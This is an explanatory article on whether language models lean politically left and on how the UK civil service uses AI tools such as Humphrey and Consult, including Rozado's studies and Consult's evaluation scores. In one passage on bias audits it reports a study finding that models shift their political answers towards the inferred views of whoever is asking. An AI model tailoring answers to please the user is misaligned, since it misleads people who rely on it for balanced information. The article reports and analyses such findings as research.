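# The UK debate over political bias in language models and the civil service's use of AI in policymaking

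## The government's AI tools and the case for using them in policymaking

The British civil service uses large language models to summarise documents, sort public responses to consultations and check advice before it reaches ministers. In October 2024 the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank, published a study finding that popular models give mostly left-leaning policy recommendations. Three months later the government launched Humphrey, a set of AI tools for officials that ran on models from some of the companies covered by the study. The dispute is over whether such tools skew or weaken the advice ministers receive, and whether the savings in time and money justify the risk.

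A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained to write, summarise and classify text on request. In *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, describes LLMs as working from patterns in vast amounts of written language and names ChatGPT and Claude as tools built on them. Developers usually train an LLM in two stages. They first produce a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies to produce a conversational model that follows instructions, like the one behind ChatGPT. Political bias can enter at either stage, through the text or the ratings, without anyone intending it.

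### Policy work and the duty of impartiality

A policy official identifies a public problem, gathers evidence, consults the people affected, costs the options and writes a submission, the short paper on which a minister bases a decision. The official then prepares briefings, helps answer MPs' questions and often helps steer a bill through Parliament. Much of this work is reading and drafting, which LLMs do quickly, but some of it is never written down. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall (the central government departments) works, argues that a model could give an official useful general advice on getting a policy adopted, but little insight into who really makes the decisions, what those people think and how their views spread through the system.

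Officials do this work for whichever party wins. In 1854 the Northcote-Trevelyan Report recommended that the government recruit by open examination and promote on merit instead of patronage, and the permanent, politically neutral civil service grew out of that. The Civil Service Code now requires officials to be impartial, which means serving governments of any party equally well and not letting personal political views determine their advice. It separately requires objectivity, which means basing advice on a rigorous analysis of the evidence.

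Both duties apply to people. An official can notice their own convictions and set them aside, but may not know what is missing from a model's fluent summary. The official is still responsible. In *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, an account of building AI tools at the trade department, Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) remark that when officials put an AI-generated summary into a submission, "their name is on it".

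### Humphrey and its suppliers

The government launched Humphrey on 21 January 2025. The name comes from Sir Humphrey Appleby, the official who runs rings round his minister in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*. In the launch announcement, the UK government's *Shake up of tech and AI usage across NHS*, ministers presented five tools:

- Consult finds themes in the responses to public consultations and sorts the responses into them.
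- Parlex searches and analyses decades of parliamentary debate, partly so that officials can anticipate how MPs will receive a policy.
- Minute transcribes meetings and summarises them.
- Redbox, a general chat assistant, summarises policy and prepares briefings.
- Lex finds and summarises the law on a given issue.

The Incubator for AI, then a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built the Humphrey tools, according to UKAuthority's *DSIT unveils Humphrey AI package for civil service*. It is a small team for the attention it gets, with about 60 people according to Wani (2026) in *How to build an AI team in government*. It predates the Labour government that launched Humphrey. The Incubator's blog index, *Insights*, lists a first-anniversary post from December 2024, and UKAuthority reports that work on Consult began early that year, when the Conservatives were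 still in office.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against the training of AI on copyrighted work, used a freedom of information request to find out whose models the tools ran on. According to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears* (2025), Consult, Lex and Parlex used OpenAI's GPT models, while Redbox used GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The government had no overarching agreement with any of the three companies. It paid for what it used through existing cloud contracts and could swap models as products improved. This makes claims about bias in Humphrey harder to assess, because a test of one GPT model does not show which way a tool leans after its developers switch to another model.

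### From Redbox to Copilot

Redbox was the tool most like ChatGPT, and the one an official could most easily use to draft advice. Its users picked a model, added their documents and asked for what they wanted. The tool had 2,000 users in February 2025 and was gaining about 150 a week, according to *Redbox*, DSIT's official transparency record for it. The Incubator's project list, *Building better government*, gives a final count of more than 6,000 users, 150,000 chats and 1.3 million messages.

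The Incubator announced in October 2025 that it was closing Redbox, and it retired the code that December. It did so because Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini had become widely available across government, not because Redbox had failed with its users. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* adds that departments were getting similar tools in Microsoft packages the government had already bought.

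Use of the commercial products grew quickly. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, began with 32,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and planned 50,000 for 2026. Staff had to take a 90-minute course before activating a licence. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, reports that more than 20,000 civil servants took part in an earlier government trial and saved 26 minutes a day each. That figure doesn't measure whether the resulting briefings were better or more balanced.

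One version of Redbox survived at the trade department, which had been adapting its own copy for two years and now calls it DBT Assist. (The department has since become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, as Apolitical's *DBT Assist* notes.) Officials choose from tools made for particular jobs instead of starting with a blank chat window. One of these tools, the Submissions Checker, reviews the papers that go up to ministers. A policy adviser told Dennen and Chernbumroong that it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases" and provides an independent check. Of all the government-built tools, it is the most closely involved in what ministers read. If it queried the evidence for tax cuts more often than the evidence for new spending, it would skew advice even though it drafts none, but nobody has reported that it does so. The department has since launched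 another tool, Ask DBT, after giving staff specialist training, as Ingham (2026) describes in *Whitehall's AI playbook*.

### The tools in use in late 2026

Consult is the tool most clearly still in use. In its roadmap for modern digital government, as it stood in early December 2026, the UK government reports 38 live consultations across 10 departments. It also plans there to open Consult to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. Lex is also live, but it is now a searchable store of legislation that officials connect to an AI assistant they already have, such as Copilot. In 2025, 400 users in 22 local authorities trialled Minute, and the Incubator has published the tool's code for other public bodies to use.

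Parlex's status is less clear. The digital government minister, Ian Murray, listed Parlex and Redbox among the pilots his department had closed, in a letter to a Commons committee reported in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He said several of the pilots had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Two months later, *Building better government* still listed Parlex, reporting more than 700 active users and a rollout to the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street, and giving an address for anyone who wanted to join. The Incubator probably stopped developing the tool but left it running. It has also released software that lets officials search Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, through the LLM they already use.

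Murray presented the closures as a shift towards "frontline big bets", and the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes the same move to fewer, larger projects. The technology department told MPs in May 2026 that most of its deadlines for improving the use of AI in government had slipped from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to the summary attached to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

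Civil servants also use unofficial AI tools. The think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 civil servants in 2025, and *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that 30% used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools their department had not supplied. So about 18% of everyone surveyed used software that their employer had neither chosen nor tested for the job. This may matter more for political bias than Humphrey does, because officials can ask general-purpose assistants, official or unofficial, open questions about what policy to adopt. These assistants are also much closer than Consult to the products that the Centre for Policy Studies examined.

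### The advocates' case

The most ambitious version of the case came from the Tony Blair Institute, the policy organisation run by the former Labour prime minister, in a report with the AI company Faculty. *Governing in the Age of AI* (Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues, 2024) describes a state caught in a "doom loop". Services that depend on labour cost more each year while productivity stagnates, so governments put off investment and hold down pay, good staff leave, and backlogs grow. The report argues that neither spending more on the same model nor cutting it back breaks the loop, but that AI might, because so much of what officials do is repeatable work on a mass scale.

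Macon-Cooney and colleagues propose that every public servant work with a team of AI co-workers that take over routine tasks. Ministers and policymakers would have a "National Policy Twin" to help them make strategic decisions; in engineering, a digital twin is a computer model that mirrors a real system. A new unit in Downing Street would drive the change. The state would train its own model for national security work, adapt an existing one into a legal adviser for officials, and build or buy its other tools based on commercial models. They estimate a net gain of £40 billion a year, or £200 billion over five years. But they say government should block systems that are not safe and explainable, and rapidly adopt those that are.

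Ministers made the same argument and cited similarly large numbers. When they launched Humphrey, they set a target of £45 billion a year in productivity savings, though this covered the whole overhaul of digital services, not just these five tools. Their claim for Consult was narrower. They said departments were paying consultants and analysts around £100,000 each time to spend months reading consultation responses, which the tool would sort in hours.

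*Building better government* puts the cost of analysing every consultation response that central government receives, about 23 million a year, at around £20 million, and the time at around 75,000 working days. If Consult eliminated that cost entirely, it would deliver less than 0.05% of the headline £45 billion. Macon-Cooney and colleagues had forecast a saving of £65 million a year on consultations, more than three times the Incubator's figure for the total cost, so the two must be counting different things or one of them is badly wrong. A better argument for Consult than the savings is that officials who can get through 50,000 responses in days have less excuse for ignoring them. Padfield (2025), writing from inside the Incubator, makes a similar case in *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*, promising better strategy, greater democracy and earlier warning when a policy starts to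 go wrong.

Laura Gilbert has argued for using AI in policymaking. She was director of data science at 10 Downing Street and headed the Incubator before becoming senior director of AI at the Tony Blair Institute, according to the Digitally Curious podcast's *From Particle Physics to Parliament*. Her argument begins with how badly people make policy now. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) writes that, at best, a team spends months testing an idea against the evidence. But more than once she watched "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement in the morning.

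Gilbert's main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, the 2014 reform that handed much of the probation service to 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts. The Ministry of Justice did not pilot the reform. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive and could not be traced to any one provider, so the contracts paid for a result nobody could properly measure. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert argues that nobody had asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws.

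This is a fair challenge to anyone who compares AI with an idealised civil service. It is a weaker argument for using AI, because people did object to the reform and ministers were unwilling to listen, a problem that software does not solve. Probation staff opposed the reform, and the Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work.

Gilbert's second example raises the question of political bias. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", and government sources presented the order as an end to "woke" language. Gilbert objects that decades of research on labelling went unread, though she grants that she can find no clean causal study showing that calling prisoners "residents" reduces reoffending. If an AI tool had shown the minister that research, Gilbert would have thought it was doing its job, but the minister might well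 have thought it was biased towards the other side. The evidence was mixed enough that neither view would have been absurd.

Support for AI in Whitehall crosses party lines. The Incubator began under the Conservatives and grew under Labour, and the plan for Consult has survived the change of prime minister from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. Danny Kruger of Reform UK, the party to the right of the Conservatives, wants AI for a different purpose, to shrink the civil service. The purpose affects the risk because replacing part of a policy team with AI leaves fewer people to check what the model produces, while using AI to help the team work faster does not.

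In early 2026 critics faulted the Treasury for taking advice from the Tony Blair Institute and from technology firms. The 2024 report helps explain their concern about how close the advocates are to the suppliers. Blair signed its foreword with Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, and the report recommends that government buy more of what companies like Faculty sell. This does not make its estimates wrong, but someone without a commercial interest needs to check them.

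Newton-Rex had made a related complaint to The Guardian in June 2025, that the government cannot effectively regulate AI companies while "baking them into its inner workings". He also wanted officials to keep a public record of Humphrey's mistakes. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and civil liberties campaigner, urged caution about bias and error, and recalled Horizon, the faulty Post Office computer system that led to the wrongful conviction of people running its branches. The technology department replied that buying from these companies does not limit its power to regulate them, just as the NHS both buys and regulates medicines. Whitehall sources added that the government publishes evaluations of its tools' accuracy. However, medicines are tested for the specific harms people fear from them, while these evaluations measure accuracy, which is not the same as political balance.

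## The Centre for Policy Studies' evidence that language models lean left

On 28 October 2024, the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS) published *The Politics of AI*, a study by David Rozado, an academic based in New Zealand. Rozado (2024) found that language models leaned left in almost every category of question he tried. Earlier researchers had mostly used American questions, on subjects such as gun control, and had often made the models pick from a fixed list of answers. Rozado wanted European questions and free-form answers, which are closer to how people use chatbots.

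### How Rozado tested the models

Rozado sent each of 24 models 30 requests on each of 20 policy topics, including housing, energy, pensions and civil rights. *‘Woke’ chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study* (Attenborough, 2024), an article for the campaign group the Free Speech Union, gives one of the templates: "Discuss ways in which the EU could refine its policies concerning" the topic. The requests produced 14,400 recommendations for the EU. Rozado then repeated the exercise for the UK.

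Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, classified the political leaning of every answer. Rozado defends this method in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, arguing that recent models label text about as well as human raters do.

Rozado also asked the models for information about politicians, parties and ideologies. The politicians had led governments in Europe's 15 most populous countries between 2000 and 2022, and the parties were the six with the most votes in each country's latest national election. GPT-4o-mini scored the sentiment of each answer as −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive). He then averaged the scores for left and right, using Wikipedia's labels to classify the politicians and parties.

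### What the models recommended

More than 80% of the recommendations for the UK leaned left, about the same share as for the EU. Rozado's British examples include higher taxes, more regulation, higher benefits, mandatory diversity training and quotas for underrepresented groups. One small model, Hugging Face's Zephyr 7B Beta, suggested giving undocumented immigrants access to healthcare, education and employment, and a route to citizenship.

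Rozado also listed the most common terms in the answers about the EU. On housing, answers from most conversational models emphasised "social housing" and "rent control", while those from a model he had trained to be right-wing emphasised developers, construction and supply. On energy, the common terms included "renewable energy" and "energy efficiency", but not "nuclear energy". On civil rights, "hate speech" was near the top of the list, which did not include "free speech", "freedom of speech" or "freedom".

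Counting terms is a crude method, since an answer can mention rent control to reject it. But the lack of references to nuclear power in advice for the EU is hard to dismiss, since France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

The sentiment scores were less uniform:

| Subject of the text | Conversational models: left | Conversational models: right | Base models: left | Base models: right |
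|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | +0.48 | +0.36 | not given | not given |
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Far left and far right | +0.06 | −0.77 | −0.18 | −0.46 |

The gap between left-wing and right-wing leaders was slight, and its direction varied by country. If the models simply disfavoured the right, this gap should have been as wide as the one for parties. One likely reason it was narrower is that heads of government mostly come from mainstream parties, whereas a country's six largest parties can include radical ones, such as Alternative for Germany, that attract much hostile coverage. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap for mainstream ideologies was as wide as the one for parties.

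Rozado highlights the scores for the extremes because his prompts differed only in the words "left" and "right". But "far left" and "far right" are not exact counterparts in ordinary English. Journalists often use "far right" for violent or openly racist groups and "far left" for socialists who sit in parliaments, so a model would produce some of this gap just by learning how people use the terms.

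### Rightwing GPT and the count of 24

Rozado built Rightwing GPT, the right-wing model in the housing example, and a counterpart called Leftwing GPT by further training a conversational model on politically one-sided text. Both leaned the way he intended. The leftward tilt is therefore not inherent in the technology, and someone with modest resources can reverse it.

Accounts differ on whether Rightwing GPT is one of the 24 models. The CPS's summary says that 23 of the 24 leaned left and that the exception was designed to be right-of-centre, which puts Rightwing GPT among the 24. Rozado's blog post counts 14,400 recommendations from 24 models and a further 1,200 from the two he built, which puts it outside them. But the post also lists "ideologically aligned" models as one of three groups that make up the 24. The recommendation counts are probably the better guide, since 24 models at 600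 recommendations each come to 14,400. Either way, the only model reported as not leaning left was designed to be right-of-centre.

### What the CPS feared

The CPS was worried about how chatbots would affect the public. Its *Left-leaning bias ‘commonplace’ in AI powered chatbots, shows new report* (2024) contrasts search engines, which offer a range of results, with chatbots, which give what may look like a definitive summary. Attenborough adds that billions of people would come to rely on these answers, and that Google had already begun putting them at the top of its search page.

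The warnings that the CPS publicised did not concern civil servants, Consult or Humphrey, which the government had not yet announced. Ministers did not later launch Humphrey in response to the CPS's warnings. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), an American follow-up published the next year, was more relevant to Whitehall because it proposed that governments buy only AI systems that meet set criteria for transparency and for reducing bias.

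### Why models might lean left

Robert Colvile, the CPS's director, said the think tank was not alleging deliberate bias, and the causes Rozado proposes don't require any. The first is the text on which developers train base models. Other researchers have found some left-leaning bias in Wikipedia, and journalists and academics in Britain and America lean left on average. But Rozado points out that encyclopaedia entries, news articles and academic papers probably make up only a small part of the training text, which also includes a mass of blogs and social media posts. He regards the source of the base models' mild lean as an open question.

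The next stage of training may add to the lean. The people who write example answers and rate the model's replies may favour answers that fit their culture, or that they think their employer wants, even if nobody tells them to take sides. The gap between left-wing and right-wing parties was 0.56 points in conversational models and 0.13 in base models, which fits this explanation.

The difference between base models and those given later training could also have a simpler explanation. Base models are bad at following instructions and often produce incoherent text. If half of a model's answers are gibberish, a rater will find little sentiment in them, and the average will move towards zero whatever the model's underlying lean. Rozado acknowledges this, and accepts that the later training may have been neutral and only made an existing lean easier to detect. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025),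 which classified 88,110 responses from 11 models, also found that those trained to follow instructions were generally further left, but any comparison with models that do not follow instructions has the same problem.

### Objections to the method

Rozado's percentages depend on where one places the political centre. He lists minimum wage increases as an example of a left-of-centre proposal, but Conservative governments raised Britain's minimum wage repeatedly between 2010 and 2024. A Conservative government also wrote the 2050 net zero target into law. A model that recommended continuing the government's existing policies would therefore have looked left-wing on some topics. The same isn't true of rent control or diversity quotas, which the party has opposed, but the other examples suggest that the 80% figure overstates how far the models were from the British mainstream.

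One way to avoid relying on a researcher's labels is to ask the public. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, Andrew Hall of Stanford and their colleagues showed models' answers to political questions to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. Since Democrats had no obvious reason to complain, this is some of the best evidence that the lean is more than a product of one researcher's labels, although it still measures the lean against American opinion.

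Another problem is that Rozado used one model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the others' answers. It did label his two one-sided models roughly as he had built them, so it was not calling everything left-wing. But *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this rater. The researchers had models vote for or against 15,765 motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, then attached different parties' names to the same motions. In all three countries, GPT-4o-mini supported a motion less when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. If a party's name affects how the model votes, it might also affect how the model scores a paragraph about that party. This is more likely to affect the sentiment scores for parties than the scores for policy recommendations, which seldom need to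 name a party.

Rozado's 2025 study partly addresses this, because one of its four methods doesn't use a rater. He took 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in the US Congress ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and 1,000 typical of Republicans ("balanced budget", "illegal immigrants"). Then he checked which party's vocabulary the models' text more closely resembled. Text from all 20 conversational models was closer to the Democrats'. When he applied the method to a million news articles, its results correlated strongly (0.80) with an independent rating of the outlets' politics. He concedes that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, which would skew the result.

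A reader commenting on Rozado's blog post raised the objection that matters most for government. The reader argued that people on the left spend more time telling governments what to do, so a request for policy recommendations will produce the kind of text that campaign groups and academics write. A libertarian who wants the state to do less rarely begins with "We recommend that EU leaders". Rozado's template does imply that the EU should "refine" its policies, and he never asked which policies it should abolish.

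The wording of the requests doesn't force a left-wing reply, since Rightwing GPT received the same requests and recommended markets and private initiative. Conversational models also favoured the left when Rozado asked only for information about parties and ideologies. Even if the wording did cause the slant, an official who asks a chatbot how to improve housing policy is making nearly the same request as Rozado and would get the same slanted list.

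### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

Developers have since replaced the models of 2024, so Rozado's percentages are out of date, but newer models still lean left in some tests. In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post experiment that used questions developed by Westwood, Hall and their colleagues. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93%.

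These three companies supplied the models behind Humphrey, so the differences between them matter to a department choosing a product. But the American scores only partly apply to Britain. GPT-5.5 lost marks for balance by endorsing universal publicly funded health insurance and arguing against the death penalty. Neither position would identify someone as left-wing in Britain, which has the NHS and abolished hanging decades ago.

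Google and OpenAI said they could not reproduce the results. Anthropic said the Post's test did not reflect normal use, which is a fair objection because the Post limited every answer to 30 words, leaving little room to present more than one view. Anthropic also said it tests every model extensively for political bias before launch, and OpenAI said it works to measure and reduce such bias. This testing is useful, but a company that writes its own test questions also decides what counts as balance, so a government buyer would want to see how the model does on questions written by someone else.

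A Swedish study of longer answers got different results. Before Sweden's 2026 election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to opinion pieces, on 107 political issues, and compared the 148,000 texts with the Swedish parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models usually ended up near the centre and favoured no single party. GPT, the most one-sided model in the Post's test, stood out for its neutral and balanced texts.

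The format of the questions probably explains part of the contrast. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found that a model completed open-ended sentences by listing several points of view, and argues that the left lean in many earlier studies may have come from making models choose between fixed answers. That cannot explain Rozado's result, since he let the models write freely. Either the models have become more balanced since 2024, or asking for recommendations brings out a lean that asking for an essay does not.

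A model's lean on general questions also does not show how it will judge a specific proposal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) first gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Their answers generally agreed most with the parties of the left. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Their votes agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right, and Barmettler compares the models to "cautious civil servants".

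That comparison would reassure Whitehall, but GPT-5.4 may have been reproducing some of the referendum results from its training text. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and the model agreed with the voters on 47 of the 48. Chen and colleagues also tested real decisions, and the models they tested sided with the left and centre-left in all three parliaments, although most of those models were small or already old.

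Stephanie Brandl and colleagues placed several leading models using a Danish election questionnaire, and found all of them at the centre or to its left (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). But when the team asked which party invented voters should choose, the models disproportionately recommended the free-market Liberal Alliance, along with the left-wing Red–Green Alliance and the centrist Moderates. Some never made the Conservatives a first choice. The models' own answers were therefore a poor guide to their voting advice. Answers also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that six models that leaned left by default moved right of centre when the user said they were a conservative Republican.

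Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the hardest model to place politically. In the Post's test, it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. In another American test by Forum AI, its biased answers mostly favoured the right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The Swedish researchers found it far from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On trans rights, it gave the Post only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public views, and The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that subject. If so, a supplier can change a model's politics on one issue without changing them on others, and a single overall bias score would not show the change.

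Tests on British subjects have mostly measured which politicians the models mention and which sources they cite. MHP Group (2026), a communications consultancy, asked chatbots about the UK's local elections and found the answers almost entirely neutral in tone. The cited sources leaned centre-left, though the most cited was the Conservative manifesto. Peec AI, an analytics firm, ran 5,000 prompts about British politics and found that the models mentioned Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, more than any other party leader, according to Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026). This doesn't show that the answers favoured him. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Rozado's UK requests with the models that officials use now.

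Officials also ask models to summarise other people's views, and models can favour the right when they do this. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which models summarised equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. Most of them gave right-leaning content more than its third of the summary, in some cases nearly two-thirds, and almost all of the extra space came from the centre's share. Small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 favoured the left. A test of what a model recommends, like the one Rozado ran for the CPS, cannot show whether the model will summarise documents fairly.

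## Whether Consult sorts public responses fairly

Consult sorts consultation responses and does not recommend policies, so a political slant in its work would differ from the one Rozado found. The tool would undercount or miss some arguments, giving ministers a false picture of what the public had told them.

### How Consult works

The tool works in two steps. In theme generation, it proposes a list of themes for each consultation question. In theme mapping, it assigns each response to one or more themes on the agreed list. Officials who do this by hand usually draw up the list from a sample of responses, whereas Consult uses all of them.

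DSIT's transparency record for Consult, published in May 2025 when the tool ran on GPT-4o, describes the first step in more detail. The model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, uses those labels to batch the responses, and extracts themes from each batch. It then merges similar themes and rewords any that imply a stance. The record calls the result a "neutral topic framework". For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

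Officials can check the work after each step. Once Consult has generated themes, policy officials read the proposed list, a longer list from before the final merge, and some example responses. They can add, merge, split or rename themes. After Consult has matched responses to themes, a reviewer sees a response beside its assigned themes and ticks or unticks boxes to correct them.

The Incubator scores the mapping with a measure called F1, which treats the reviewer's labels as correct. Suppose Consult gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes were right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

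F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

The evaluators do this for every response and take the average. There is no agreed threshold for a good score, and people often disagree about themes, so the most useful benchmark is how closely two reviewers agree with each other.

### The Scottish test

Consult was first used live on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew just over 2,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.76 between Consult's themes and the reviewers', who left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier, unpublished test, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. By these figures, Consult agreed with a reviewer slightly less than a second reviewer did, although the two tests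 used different material.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more to policy than the exact counts. They illustrate this with Question 2, which had ten themes. These are the six most common:

| Theme | Consult's count | Consult's rank | Reviewers' count | Reviewers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 1 | 250 | 2 |
| B | 277 | 2 | 329 | 1 |
| C | 109 | 3 | 142 | 3 |
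| D | 61 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| E | 68 | 4 | 74 | 4 |
| F | 53 | 6 | 71 | 5 |

Consult and the reviewers ranked the same three themes highest, but with first and second place swapped. Consult put A ahead by 41 responses and the reviewers put B ahead by 79, so a minister who asked for the most common point would have got a different answer depending on which ranking was used. Most themes on the other questions moved about one place or less, but on two questions a single theme moved five places.

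Consult was much worse at detecting when the list of themes was incomplete. Reviewers used the label "Other", meant for relevant points that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No reason given", so Consult had recorded people as giving no reason when they had given one. This is the most worrying result in the evaluation because it affects people with unusual arguments, whose views a count of themes already tends to obscure.

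Not all of the 793 were Consult's mistakes. Reviewers sometimes overlooked a theme that was on the list, and sometimes used "Other" because they had nowhere to put a negative response. A list of neutrally worded topics may have no place for a response that simply dislikes the plan. When they reread the responses, they found that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing points, and concluded that they should have trusted that list more and made fewer changes to it.

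The reviewers also thought that Consult had reduced their own bias. One said it "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent", because people were no longer projecting their preconceptions onto the responses. This is plausible, since an official who has worked on a policy for a year knows which arguments to expect, but nobody measured the reviewers' bias with and without the tool. Officials' preconceptions also differ, so they may partly cancel out across a team, whereas one model would apply the same slant to every response in every department.

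### The water test and the 83% figure

The responses to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales for the government, were a much larger test of Consult. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It scored 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

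The announcement also said that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. A high score is easier for Consult to reach because it could match either group on each response, while each group could match only the other. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) left out that matching one group was enough and reported 83% agreement "with human analysts".

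The Incubator gives a fairer comparison in its own summary on *Insights*, where it reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. That is still higher than the 55%, but by 9 to 14 percentage points instead of 28.

The figures also provide better evidence for Consult than the figure ministers chose. If 64% and 69% are the scores for the two groups, Consult must have matched both groups on about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83). The groups matched each other on 55%, so they agreed on a different answer from Consult's on only about 5%. This evidence is weakened because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own.

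Even an accurate count of responses does not measure public opinion. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported that about 48,300 of its 50,114 responses came through campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The Commission merged campaign answers into its main analysis where the questions matched and considered the rest separately. Its experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies and regulators. A theme's rank could therefore depend on who had organised a campaign, however well Consult sorted the responses.

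### Whether reviewers follow the tool

People tend to stick close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees Consult's themes already ticked may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves. That would raise Consult's score without making it more accurate.

The best evidence on this comes from a separate tool that the Department for Transport built with the Alan Turing Institute, using Google's Gemini models. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool scored 0.75 against researchers when they labelled responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when they started from its answers and edited what they disagreed with.

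Some of that gap is probably anchoring, a risk that the department acknowledges. But the two tests used different datasets, so nobody can say how much. The blind test covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses, many of them labelled with help from crowdworkers. The other test covered 720 responses to seven questions from live consultations, and used themes that the tool had proposed and officials had tidied up. Still, the lowest score on any of those seven questions (0.91) was above the highest in the blind test (0.90). To measure anchoring, the department could give the same responses to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the tool's answers.

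One early test of Consult seems to have been blind. According to DSIT's record, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague gave the answers they considered right. Consult agreed with the senior colleague on themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The test was small and used an early version, but its results were less favourable to Consult than those of later tests.

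Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' plans to reform health and disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer, and two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. These scores are hard to compare because they come from different phases of the test, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases.

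A side test on responses from a campaign website suggests how much the change of phase could affect scores. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The increase could be due to clearer themes or to reviewers being more willing to accept what they saw. Either way, Consult's second-phase scores are not comparable with people's first-phase scores.

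### The claimed savings

In May 2025 ministers presented the whole cost of analysing consultations, 75,000 days and £20 million a year, as a possible saving, but Consult could save all of it only if people did none of the work. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* spreads this cost over 500 consultations, an average of 150 days and £40,000 each.

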